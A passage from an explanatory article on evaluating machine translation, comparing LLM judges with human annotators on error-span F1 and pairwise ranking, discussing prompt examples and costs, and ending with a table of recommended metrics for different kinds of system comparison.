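| Awkward wording | 0.19 | 0.01–0.13 |

The human figure of 0.51 is a practical ceiling, because when a judge marks a span that an annotator left alone, we often can't tell which of them is wrong. The models came fairly close to the human level on major errors but not on minor ones, which increasingly determine the ranking of strong systems. Even people rarely agreed on awkward wording, the category closest to the dispute over style.

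On WMT's 2025 ratings, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with annotators on overall scores significantly more than the annotators agreed with each other in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, and significantly less in 20.

Popov and colleagues got better results with stronger models and more careful prompts. Three professional linguists independently annotated each of 600 English-to-Russian translations, and the researchers used two of the three sets of annotations as the standard.

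| Evaluator | F1 on error spans | Picks the better of two translations |
|---|---|---|
| The third expert | 45.5 | 75.3% |
| WMT's own annotators | 20.6 | 42.7% |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-5.4 | 31.3 | 58.7% |
| New prompt with GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | 67.0% |
| New prompt, three models' reports merged | 52.1 | 69.3% |

With the new prompt, judges found errors about as well as an expert did, but they were still worse at picking the translation with the better MQM score. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone nearly matched the expert on that task, at 74.7%. WMT's annotators found only 12.3% of the errors the experts marked, so when a judge disagrees with WMT's ratings, the ratings may be wrong.

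F1 depended on the quality of the examples in the prompt. Two examples that several experts annotated together raised it, while examples from WMT's annotations lowered it from 39.3 to 37.0. Almaghout and colleagues used no examples in their main tests, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The gains also depended on which annotations the reports were scored against. Against WMT's sparser annotations for English to Italian, the merged reports scored 18.2, below a second annotator's 22.6.

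Showing the judge two translations of the same source together helped it rank them. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 59.3% to 67.0% for accuracy and from 67.0% to 73.9% for fluency, but it didn't get better at finding errors. This method is cheap enough to use routinely. Popov and colleagues estimate that judging 10,000 translations this way with GPT-5.4 would cost $75, compared with $48,920 for one pass by professional experts.

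### Which metric to use for which comparison

The best choice depends mainly on how the systems differ and whether a good human reference exists.

| Comparison | Where to start | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one system | chrF and COMET-22 with a human reference | Tuning that changed the system's style or used either metric |
| A commercial model and a dedicated translation system | A strong judge from a company that built neither, shown both translations together, plus chrF | Preferences that the judge shares with the commercial model |
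| A system whose developers tuned it on neural metrics | A judge that played no part in building it, plus chrF | High scores from COMET, CometKiwi and MetricX |
| Two translations of a single paragraph | A bilingual reader | Small differences on any automatic metric |
| Dialects and languages with little training data | A check of language and script, then chrF with a human reference | Judges that accept the wrong variety |
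| Literary or marketing text | Professional translators comparing versions directly | Judges and error counts that favor literal wording |

CometKiwi takes little compute and needs no reference, so it can still help sort a large number of translations for review, but the 2025 results make it a poor choice for choosing between systems. With any judge, it is worth having a person rate a sample of the same translations first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) did this for translations from Pali, checking the models' labels for 3,000 items against 500 that the author had labeled by hand.
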